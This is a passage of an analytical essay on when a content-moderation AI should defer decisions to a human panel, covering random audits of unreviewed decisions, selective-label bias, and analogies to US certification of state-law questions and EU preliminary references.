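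Retraining on the 300 verdicts can also distort the forecasts. An error towards doubt tends to correct itself, because a post with a mistaken 60% forecast goes to the panel, and the verdict becomes training data. An error towards confidence tends to persist, because the post doesn't go to the panel. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this error can be as large as the model allows. In their example, a lender has two kinds of loan applicant, all of whom would repay. It lends only to the rarer kind and sees that they all repay. Its model uses a single number to link kind and repayment, so retraining that makes it more confident that the rarer kind repays also makes it equally more confident that the common kind doesn't.

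Something similar could happen on the platform if most of the 300 posts come from heated arguments, where panel members read a smiley as a sign of joking and keep 97% of the posts that have one. The AI would then forecast the same 97% chance of being kept for a calm post that mocks someone's stammer and ends with a smiley, and would keep it without convening a panel. If panels would remove 30% of such posts, the AI's error rate on them is 30%, ten times the 3% it expects.

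### Referring some posts at random

The platform can solve this by giving every post that the AI would decide alone some chance of reaching the panel.

1. The AI records its decision on each of these posts.
2. A random draw picks a fixed share of them, here 3%, for the panel.
3. The panel decides them without knowing the AI's answer or that the post came from the draw.
4. The platform counts the reversals and divides each one by the post's chance of referral.

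The draw picks 291 of the 9,700 posts. If the panel reverses 6 of them, the reversal rate is about 2%. Each reversal represents about 33 posts (1/0.03), so the panel would reverse about 200 of the AI's decisions on the 9,700 posts. It has corrected six of these, and the other 194 or so remain in place. Because six is a small count, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from roughly 75 to 430.

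If the AI's forecasts for these posts average 98%, it expected 194 reversals. With c = 0.10, having the panel sit on all 9,700 posts would have been as bad as 970 wrong decisions, so on average it is right to leave these posts to the AI. But the AI may still handle some kinds of post badly. If five of the six reversals come from a group of 500 posts, of which the draw picked 15, the panel would reverse about a third of the AI's decisions in that group, and the AI should defer on it. Searching enough groups will turn up one like this by chance, so the platform should check the result against the next month's draw.

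The audit also uses a lot of the panel's time. The 291 sittings nearly double its workload, add 29.1 to the loss and directly correct six decisions. The platform can get more out of them by referring doubtful posts more often, as long as it weights each reversal by the right amount:

| AI's forecast | Posts decided alone | Chance of referral | Referred | Reversed | Weight of each reversal | Estimated reversals |
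|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 98% | 8,700 | 1% | 87 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% to 98% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The total is again 200. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 7.3% (21 reversals in 287 sittings), or about 710 reversals. With the weights, however, a single reversal in the top group changes the estimate by 100. Engineers should use the same weights when they retrain the AI on these verdicts, since otherwise the doubtful posts would dominate again.

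*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers choose which claims to investigate partly at random. Insurers typically investigate the most suspicious claims, which can give them a wrong picture of fraud. If ten claims arrive and there is time to check one, the proposed method picks one at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. Simulations suggest that this method learns the true pattern of fraud over time, but there is no proof yet.

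The chance of referral must never be zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two conditions to get exact estimates from selected labels. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label doesn't depend on what the label would be. The second is that every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. An AI that defers using only recorded features meets the first condition, but without random referral it violates the second on every post it decides itself. This is probably why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the record contains everything relevant.

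*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses the same problem in AI systems where one component controls which actions another may carry out. In the worst case, the first component gives an action a low score, the action never happens, and no outcome ever corrects the score. The paper suggests auditing blocked actions at a known rate that doesn't depend on the scores. Dang and colleagues' system also uses randomness, choosing with a small probability at random among all the possible answers and experts. This wouldn't suit the platform. It would sometimes remove a harmless post at random and learn nothing from it, because only a sitting produces a verdict.

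User appeals can't replace a random draw. Forty successful appeals show that there were at least 40 reversals, but not how many users gave up. Users also appeal for reasons that the AI can't see, which violates the first condition.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a different method, *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and removes those the model rates riskiest, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The model and the stricter judge can then be compared on how many of the defendants they release fail to return. A platform could adapt this by running a cautious AI on a random tenth of posts, letting it decide alone only when its forecast is above 97%. The panel's verdicts on the rest of that tenth would show how an AI with a 90% threshold does between 90% and 97%. The platform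 would still need to send the panel a random draw of posts above 97%, since this method yields no verdicts on them.

### How many sittings a check needs

Suppose that the panel reverses none of n randomly referred decisions. The true reversal rate, r, may still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no reversals is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

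r = 3 / n.

| Referrals without a reversal | Upper bound on the reversal rate | Chance of seeing no reversals if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically 0 |

After 30 sittings without a reversal, the reversal rate could still be just below 10%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 300 sittings without a reversal. A single reversal in n sittings raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

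The AI should decide alone if the reversal probability is below c/s, where s is the severity, so the platform needs about 3s/c referrals without a reversal to bring the bound that low. With c = 0.10, that is 30 referrals for ordinary posts and 600 for posts where a reversal is 20 times as bad. The sittings add 3s to the loss whatever c is, because a lower c requires proportionally more of them. For ordinary posts, this equals three wrong decisions for each kind of post that the platform wants to check separately, which is a small loss if the kind is common.

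A citizens' assembly that settles four questions a year would need seven and a half years to hear 30 randomly referred questions, and 75 years to hear 300, even if it did nothing else. Its members and public opinion would change many times before then. So this method could not show that an AI deciding questions in the assembly's place rarely got the assembly's answer wrong.

The organisers could learn more from each sitting by recording the votes as well as the verdict. Suppose the AI forecasts that 80% of members will approve a proposal and 77% do. This is better evidence of the AI's accuracy than the approval alone, because it shows an error of 3 points when, under simple majority, an error of about 30 would have been needed to get the verdict wrong. Ten sittings with errors of two or three points make an error of 30 seem unlikely. But this assumes that the AI's large mistakes have the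 same causes as its small ones, and an AI that misreads a piece of slang can forecast approval when members vote 95 to 5 against. Smaller panels would be easier to convene, but the organisers would then be checking the AI against a different body.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest being pessimistic about cases without labels. Their method starts with a range that contains the true probability of each label, and trains the model against approximately the worst value in that range. How much the resulting model differs from one trained on every label depends on how many cases lack labels and how wide the ranges are. In a lending simulation, the method did almost as well as training with all the labels. But with four assembly verdicts a year, the range for most questions would be close to 0 to 1, and an AI that assumed the worst would defer on every question.

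### Filling in the missing verdicts

Another approach is to predict the answers that experts never gave. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) does this so that every expert doesn't have to label every training case. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between two steps. It estimates the missing answers from a model of each expert, the true label and the current deferral rule, then retrains everything on the completed data. It can also keep each expert's share of the cases within set limits, which would suit a platform with a fixed number of sittings. In tests that deleted experts' answers at random, up to 70% of them on a standard image set, it matched or beat earlier methods.

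The platform meets neither condition of that test. Its verdicts are missing for the posts where the AI was confident, so they aren't missing at random. It also has no true label from which to infer the panel's verdict. Without one, the method could only fill in its own forecast. An unjudged post with a 97% forecast would count in training as 0.97 of a "keep" and 0.03 of a "remove", as the model already predicted, so the post would not change the model.

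*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* goes further and generates artificial expert answers. A model predicts whether an expert would label an image correctly. If so, the method uses the true label as the expert's answer, and if not, it uses a random wrong label. With 100 labelled images per expert, the best systems reached about 89% accuracy on a standard image set, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. Each of the ten simulated experts was always right about eight of the ten kinds of image and always wrong about the other two.

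When the panel's verdict is the standard, the panel is always right, so for posts it hasn't reviewed, the method would have to copy a verdict that doesn't exist. The method also requires experts to treat similar cases consistently, but the panel would decide some posts differently at a second sitting. During training, the method treats any prediction with at least 95% confidence as certain. For 1,000 posts with a 97% forecast, it would ignore the 30 verdicts expected to go the other way. Predicted answers can extend the panel's decisions to similar posts, but the platform still needs random referrals to find out which posts the panel treats as similar.

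### When the panel changes

An audit also goes out of date. Mou and colleagues trained systems to adapt to an expert whose accuracy changes over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system keeps track of whether the expert was right on recently deferred cases. On an image set, with experts simulated from real annotators' accuracy curves, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time.

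Most of this gain came from learning the usual pattern of the drift. When the expert followed the same curve as in training, withholding all feedback reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, contributing up to 0.58 points in a test where the expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. A change in what users consider harassment probably follows no repeating curve, so the platform would depend on feedback. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert recovers, and suggest deferring occasionally to find out.

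They also assume that the correct answers stay the same while the expert changes. When the verdict is the standard, the correct answers change with the panel, so an AI that was right in January can be wrong in December without having changed. Suppose a news story raises the reversal rate on the posts the AI decides alone from 2% to 6%. With 291 random referrals a month, the platform would expect about 17 reversals instead of 6. With 30 referrals, it would expect 1.8 instead of 0.6 and would have a 16% chance of seeing none.

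Not every change in the verdicts should count as a change in the standard. If panels removed more harmless posts late in the morning, as the radiologists flagged more healthy patients, most people would blame fatigue and move the sittings earlier. They would be judging the verdicts by the hypothetical standard of what a rested panel would decide. An AI that learned to predict the effect of the time of day would match more verdicts without helping anyone.

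### When the AI changes the panel

The AI's decisions may change what members vote for. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that alter the behaviour they predict. Valdrighi and colleagues start from an earlier result that repeated retraining settles on a *stable* model if people's reactions to it are weak enough. A model is stable if retraining on the reactions it causes gives the same model, though it need not be the best one.

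With a panel, two opposite policies can both be stable. Suppose users would split evenly on whether to remove a joke if the AI left the matter alone. If the AI removes every copy, users get used to its absence, and 60% come to favour removal. If the AI keeps every copy, only 40% do. A panel of 101 would then reverse the AI about 2% of the time under either policy. Random referral would therefore confirm whichever policy the AI adopted, even if it chose that policy because it misread a few early verdicts, and both policies would have the same low verdict loss.

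This differs from ordinary drift because the audit works correctly and still can't detect the problem, since the panel does agree with the AI. If the verdict settles what counts as harassment, the AI's answer has become correct, partly because the AI kept giving it. How strongly voters react in this way is an open question, and the lending simulation provides no evidence about it.

The platform could look for such an effect by having the AI leave the joke alone in some randomly chosen communities and remove it in others, then comparing how panels drawn from the two groups vote. Users who belong to both kinds of community would make the comparison less clear. If the panels disagreed, the platform would have to decide which group's verdict to treat as the standard. Panels from the communities where the AI left the joke alone have the better claim, because the AI's decisions did not help produce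 their verdicts.

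## Courts that refer questions to the court whose answer is final

In the United States and the European Union, judges often have to apply law on which another court has the last word. If that court hasn't ruled on a point, they can predict its answer and decide the case themselves, or they can refer the question to it. The platform's AI has the same two options with the panel.

### Erie guesses

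US federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states, and most of these depend on state law. For almost a century, federal judges could apply their own version of the common law, so litigants could get a different law by choosing a different court. For example, Kentucky's highest court considered monopolies at railway stations illegal, so a Kentucky taxi company that wanted to enforce one dissolved itself, reincorporated in Tennessee and won in the federal courts in 1928. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Since then, federal courts have had to apply state law as the state's legislature or highest court has declared it.

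If the state's highest court has not addressed the point, the federal judge usually predicts what it would decide, which lawyers call an *Erie guess*. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2019) describes a case in which a truck driver in Minnesota swerved to avoid deer and overturned his trailer. A couple drove into it and sued the trucking company for choosing its driver carelessly. Minnesota's Supreme Court had never recognised such a claim against a company that hires an independent contractor. The federal judge considered the factors the state court uses for new claims, such as whether other states recognise them, and let the case go ahead.

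A federal judge predicting how a state's highest court would rule considers that court's past decisions, its rulings on similar questions and its passing remarks. If a lower state court has ruled on the point, the judge should follow it unless other evidence convincingly shows that the highest court would disagree. The judge can also predict that the highest court will abandon its own precedent. In 1957 a federal appeals court made this prediction about Mississippi's Supreme Court, which abandoned the precedent nine years later. A forecaster that only counted past verdicts would have expected the old rule to survive.

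Glassman, in *Making State Law in Federal Court*, argues that *Erie* does not say how federal courts should find out what state law is, and that they should use independent judgment instead of forecasting a state court's decision. Glassman's judge resembles Hart's player, who applies the scoring rule instead of predicting the scorer. Most federal appeals courts do predict, however, so the verdict loss fits what they do, since it counts a guess as wrong if the state's highest court would have decided differently.

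### Certifying the question

The alternative is *certification*, in which a federal court sends the question of state law to the state's highest court and uses the answer to decide the case. This resembles deferral, except that the federal court keeps the case. An older method, *abstention*, leaves the issue to the state courts and usually takes longer and costs more.

In *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that certification is optional even when state law is in doubt. It considered certification particularly suitable in that case because the question was new, Florida law was very unsettled, and the federal judges sat in New York and were "outsiders" to Florida law. Ripple and Gallagher (2020), in *Certification Comes of Age*, a federal appeals judge and his law clerk, describe how the test has developed since then. A federal court that is considering certification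 has to work through roughly these steps:

1. It checks that the state's highest court accepts questions from it. Illinois, for example, accepts them only from the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for its region.
2. It checks that no precedent settles the point. If one does, the federal court must follow it and can't certify just to see whether the state court still agrees with it, even if the precedent is old.
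3. It checks that the answer matters. Indiana requires that the answer determine the outcome of the case, whereas Illinois and Wisconsin require only that it may do so.
4. It asks whether it is "genuinely uncertain" about the answer.
5. It weighs the delay and the work for the state court against the benefits.

For the last two steps, a federal court in Iowa used six factors, which Shaull lists: how unsettled the question is, how much the available legal materials would help, how well the court knows the state's law, how busy both courts are, how often the question will recur, and whether the delay would harm the parties.

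Ripple and Gallagher counted certified questions with a keyword search of federal appeals decisions. Adding up their figures for the twelve regional courts gives 228 questions in 158 cases from 2015 to early 2020, compared with 191 questions from 1990 to 1994. The whole increase came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states and went from 23 to 84. The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota down to Arkansas, fell from 11 to 2. These counts leave out cases in which a court considered certifying but guessed instead, so they don't show how uncertain a court must be before it certifies.

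The last four answered questions from the Seventh Circuit took just over nine months on average. Some older estimates of the typical delay were a year or fifteen months, but Ripple and Gallagher traced these to a 1969 article and to cases from 1963 to 1975.

### What judges consider when they certify

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, studied certification in its early years. For *Certifying Questions of State Law*, Seron (1983) identified 49 recent cases in which a state court had answered a certified question and sent a questionnaire to the 64 federal judges who had sat on them. Of the 49 judges who replied, 41 found certification extremely useful, and 21 reported that the answer had resolved the case.

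| Factor | Judges who gave it "great weight" |
|---|---|
| The question required interpreting a new or previously uninterpreted state statute | 59% |
| The issue in the case closely matched a question of state law | 55% |
| The state had a strong interest in that area of law | 47% |
| Avoiding inconsistency with later state court decisions | 37% |
| Past experience of how useful state courts' answers are | 35% |

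Avoiding inconsistency is the factor closest to the probability of reversal, and only about a third of the judges gave it great weight. But a guess about a new, uninterpreted statute is also likely to be wrong, so the first factor partly measures the probability of reversal too.

The study can't show how often state courts accept certified questions, because it included only questions they had answered. Seron had seen no data on refusals. All the judges in the sample had taken part in a successful certification, so their high opinion of it may not be typical.

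One of these judges decided a case about a state law that no court had interpreted, then learned that he could certify the question to the state's supreme court, so he withdrew his order and did so. The state court reached the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that his original ruling would otherwise have been the only decision on that law, and people would have relied on it until the state court eventually contradicted it.

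### How often the guesses were wrong

Shaull selected 100 cases in which the Eighth Circuit or one of its ten trial courts had made an Erie guess, or prediction of state law, and used legal citation databases to see how the states later responded.

| Response by the state | Guesses | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Highest court never cited the guess | 72 | About 40 of the guesses were at least fifteen years old |
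| Endorsed | 23 | Some of the endorsements came from lower state courts |
| Rejected | 5 | One of the rejections came from a legislature |

Shaull treats silence as a form of agreement and concludes that federal courts should continue to guess. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but also with very different ones, because the share of wrong guesses could be anywhere from 5%, if all 72 ignored guesses were right, to 77%, if all 72 were wrong. Of the 28 guesses that drew a response, 5 (18%) were rejected. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36%, and it applies to the other 72 only if the 28 are typical of them. A legislature that rejects a guess may be changing the law, so its rejection doesn't necessarily show that the guess was wrong when the court made it.

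A state court's silence about a federal court's prediction of its law is weak evidence that it agrees, even when it has had opportunities to respond. In 2005 the Eighth Circuit predicted how the Iowa Supreme Court would treat an accident victim who may have been partly at fault, in cases where the accident itself suggests negligence. The Iowa court later ruled on that kind of negligence claim three times without discussing the prediction.

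The results also varied between states. Minnesota's courts endorsed half of the 14 guesses about their state's law, while Missouri's rejected more than 15% of 19. All the guesses rejected in Missouri concerned insurance law and came from the Eighth Circuit itself. One reason for Missouri's higher rejection rate may be that federal courts can't certify questions there. A state statute allows certification, but the Missouri Supreme Court held in 1990 that the state constitution gives the court no power to answer certified questions. Federal judges therefore have to guess on every unsettled question of Missouri law, including the hardest.

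Ripple and Gallagher cite a federal judge's list of mistaken predictions about Pennsylvania and New Jersey law, and add one about informed consent to medical treatment in Wisconsin. Clerkin (2021) studied guesses that a state court would depart from its own precedent, and calls them "verified" or "rejected" according to what the state court did later. These terms do not label a guess correct or incorrect. That is appropriate because a state court that rejects a guess nine years later may have different judges from the court the federal judge was trying to predict.

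### When the case has already closed

When a federal court wrongly predicts state law, the state court's later ruling usually comes too late for the parties. In 1987, the Second Circuit predicted that New York would recognise a defence based on the owner's failure to search for a stolen painting, so the owner lost. Four years later, in a different case, New York's highest court rejected that rule because it would encourage trade in stolen art. The owner tried to reopen her case, but in 1994 the Second Circuit left the judgment in place. It admitted that its prediction had been wrong but saw nothing in *Erie* to suggest that "consistency must be achieved at the expense of finality".

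The verdict loss counts that case as one reversal, like any other wrong guess, but a wrong guess can affect many other people before a state court corrects it. In 1988 the Eighth Circuit held that, under Missouri law, insurance for "damages" did not cover certain court-ordered payments. Missouri's Supreme Court rejected this reading in 1997, so insurers could cite the federal ruling for nine years.

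### The European test for an obvious answer

The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what EU law means. Any national court can ask it for an interpretation. A court whose decision nobody can appeal, such as a supreme court, must do so when the case depends on an unsettled point of EU law. In recent years the Court of Justice has received more than 500 references a year, from courts at every level, and it takes well over a year on average to answer.

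In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice set out when a last-instance court may decide a question of EU law for itself. The court need not refer a question that is irrelevant to the case, that the Court of Justice has already answered, or whose answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. Before relying on the last exception, it must be convinced that the answer is "equally obvious" to the courts of the other member states and to the Court of Justice. It must also bear in mind that EU law has several equally valid language versions and uses its own terminology.

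A national court that follows *CILFIT* therefore has to predict whether other judges who are also trying to forecast the Court of Justice would reach the same answer. Their answers are evidence about whether the national court's own forecast is mistaken. The platform in earlier sections instead measured how far its users or panel members would split.

Suppose that two supreme courts each predict the Court of Justice correctly 90% of the time on questions of a certain kind, and that their errors are independent. If they agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the Court of Justice would contradict them is

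0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.012.

If the two courts disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, so one foreign ruling changes the national court's probability of reversal from 0.10 to 0.012 if the courts agree or 0.50 if they disagree. With c = 0.05, the national court should decide the question itself if they agree and refer it if they disagree. Disagreement among panel members couldn't help in this way with the slang post, where only the AI was in doubt. A second AI that had learned the slang from different data could have shown that the first was unreliable.

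As with judge and jury, the calculation gives too favorable a result if the courts make the same mistakes or if one follows the other's published ruling.

### How the test has changed

Read strictly, the *CILFIT* conditions are almost impossible to meet, since no judge can check how courts in every member state would read the law in every official language. Advocate General Nils Wahl, advising the Court of Justice in a later case, compared finding a truly obvious case under the strict test to finding a unicorn. National courts still relied on the exception, though not always in the same way.

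Two cases that the Court of Justice decided on the same day in 2015 show how the test depends on the kind of disagreement. In *Ferreira da Silva*, Portugal's Supreme Court had decided without a reference that an airline's takeover of a charter company's flights was not a "transfer of a business", which would have protected the employees. Lower courts had reached conflicting decisions on that concept, and it had caused frequent difficulties in other member states. The Court of Justice held that the Portuguese court should have referred the question, and that the takeover was a transfer. In *X and van Dijk*, a lower Dutch court had doubted the answer to a question and referred it. The Court held that this doubt alone did not oblige the Dutch Supreme Court to refer the question, because it could still find the answer obvious.

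The Court restated the test in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), which began as a dispute over payments for cleaning Italian railway stations. Advocate General Michal Bobek had proposed dropping the question of what other courts would think. Under his test, a last-instance court would have to refer a general question of interpretation if it had more than one reasonable answer and existing rulings didn't settle it. The Court instead kept the requirement that the answer be equally obvious to other last-instance courts and to itself, but made it easier to apply:

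- A national court doesn't have to examine every language version of a provision, though it must consider differences it knows about.
- The existence of another possible reading doesn't create reasonable doubt unless that reading is sufficiently plausible.
- A court that knows of conflicting rulings, within its own country or between countries, must be "particularly vigilant" before it calls the answer obvious.
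- A court that decides not to refer must explain which of the three exceptions applies.

A known conflict between courts is a strong reason to refer a question but doesn't automatically require a reference. In *Kubera* (2024), the Court held that even a supreme court that chooses which appeals to hear can't refuse one on the ground that it raises no important issue without first checking whether it has to refer a question of EU law. If a party asked for a reference, the supreme court also has to give reasons.

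The duty to refer is rarely enforced. In 2018 the Court found for the first time that a member state had broken EU law because its highest court had failed to refer a question. France's Conseil d'État had declined to follow an earlier ruling about British tax law, which it thought didn't apply to the French tax. The Court interpreted the law differently, and inferred from this that the answer could not have been obvious. But the disagreement doesn't prove that the chance of disagreement was high enough to require a referral, since even a 1% chance sometimes comes true.

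These cases show that national courts sometimes use the exception too freely, but not how often. The Court of Justice usually learns of a case only when a court refers it, a disappointed party sues the state, or the European Commission intervenes.

### The courts and the deferral rule

The verdict-based rule calls for referring a case when severity times the probability of reversal exceeds the burden of convening the procedure. Neither legal system uses numbers, but each has parts that correspond to these terms.

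| | Verdict-based rule | Certification in the US | Reference by a last-instance court in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body whose answer is final | The panel | The state's highest court | The Court of Justice |
| When to refer | s × reversal probability > c | Genuine uncertainty, no controlling precedent, and an answer that may decide the case | Any reasonable doubt about an unsettled point that matters to the case |
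| Effect of the convening cost | Raises the bar for referral | One reason not to certify | None, once there is reasonable doubt |
| Whether referral is compulsory | Yes, if the condition holds | No | Yes |
| Whether the final body may decline | No | Yes | Only for reasons such as a hypothetical or irrelevant question |

The American test is closer to the rule because judges weigh the delay against the risk of a wrong guess. The table's European column leaves out the delay, even though the delay is longer than in Ripple's four cases. If "reasonable doubt" starts at a 2% chance of reversal and the cost of waiting for an answer, c, is 0.10, the European test behaves like the verdict-based rule with s = 5. It also behaves that way with s = 1 and an authority cost of 0.08, since 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. A duty to refer could rest on either ground, and the conditions in *CILFIT* don't distinguish between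 them.

Shaull's count gives a rough idea of when American courts should guess the answer instead of certifying the question. If 5% of guesses are wrong, a court should certify a typical question only if the delay is less than 5% as bad as a wrong decision. If 18% are wrong, that threshold rises to 18%. These averages are still a poor guide to a single case.

### What the courts consider and the rule leaves out

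Some federal judges prefer to guess on questions that may never come up again and certify those that will. Suppose that a guess has a 5% chance of being wrong, the loss from certifying is c = 0.10, and federal courts will follow the guess in ten later cases before the state court rules. For the first case alone, guessing is better because its expected loss is 0.05. Over all eleven cases, the expected loss from guessing is 0.55, while certifying once settles the question for all of them with a loss of 0.10. Raising s in the rule can account for the later cases, but this requires an estimate of how often the question will recur.

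By the same reasoning, the platform has a reason to convene the panel on a fast-spreading joke, even if the AI is fairly sure of the verdict, as long as later panels follow the ruling.

State courts can refuse certified questions. According to Koehn Breland (2024), few states say how they decide whether to answer, none requires its court to give reasons, and a refusal can take months. The federal court then has to guess the answer, and may be reluctant to certify again. The possibility of refusal raises the federal court's threshold for certifying, just as void sittings raise the AI's threshold for deferring. With c = 0.10, if the state court refuses one question in four and a refusal takes as long as an answer, the threshold rises from 10% to 13.3%.

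A panel with the right to decline could protect its own time, and the platform could learn from its refusals which posts members consider too trivial to discuss. If the panel gave no reasons, the AI couldn't tell whether it had declined a post because the post was unimportant or because the panel lacked time.

The single number c does not show how the burden of certification is divided. When a federal court certifies a question, the parties wait and the state's judges do extra work, while the federal judges are spared some. The Second Circuit has warned that certification must not become a way to shift work onto courts that are at least as busy. The conditions that state courts set on certification also protect them against this.

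A court that refers a question can ask the wrong one. Seron describes an early case in which the Fifth Circuit discovered, seven years after the case had ended, that it had done so. State courts may now rewrite the questions they receive. For the deferral rule, a sitting on the wrong question is like an improper sitting that nobody notices, and it brings an expert error back into the loss.

A state court's answer is final only on state law and must still comply with the US Constitution. One judge in Seron's survey warned against certifying when it would delay the enforcement of a constitutional right, citing the racial civil rights cases of 1956 to 1965 as an example. Certifying those questions would have sent them to southern state courts, whose own conduct was in dispute. The rule compares only reversal probability and cost, so it would treat these questions like any others. The platform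 has the same problem with a post whose removal would burden a minority that the panel always outvotes.

### Differences between a bench and a panel

State supreme court judges stay in office for years, publish their reasons and usually follow their own precedents. A forecaster can read those reasons, and the court would probably give the same answer if it heard the question again soon afterward. Most of the uncertainty in an Erie guess therefore comes from the federal judge's ignorance, not from chance in who decides. A panel of eleven randomly chosen users gives the AI only a verdict and perhaps a vote count, and another panel might decide the opposite. If 18% of Erie guesses really are wrong, forecasts of such panels' verdicts on equally unsettled questions would probably be wrong more often.

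The state court's answer also isn't purely constitutive, even though federal judges must treat it as the standard. When Missouri's Supreme Court rejected the Eighth Circuit's reading of its insurance law, it wrote that the federal judges had misconstrued that law. The Missouri judges could not have called it a misreading if they thought the law was merely whatever they were about to say. Under the hypothetical relation, or Hart's account of a final but fallible scorer, a guess that the state court rejects may even have been the better reading, though a federal court scored on matching the state court would get no credit for it.

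Federal courts also can't check their guesses by referring questions at random, as a platform could to audit its AI. They can certify only questions from live cases whose outcome may depend on the answer. A state court corrects a wrong guess only if the same point comes up in a later state case, the losing side pursues it far enough, and the court chooses to decide it.
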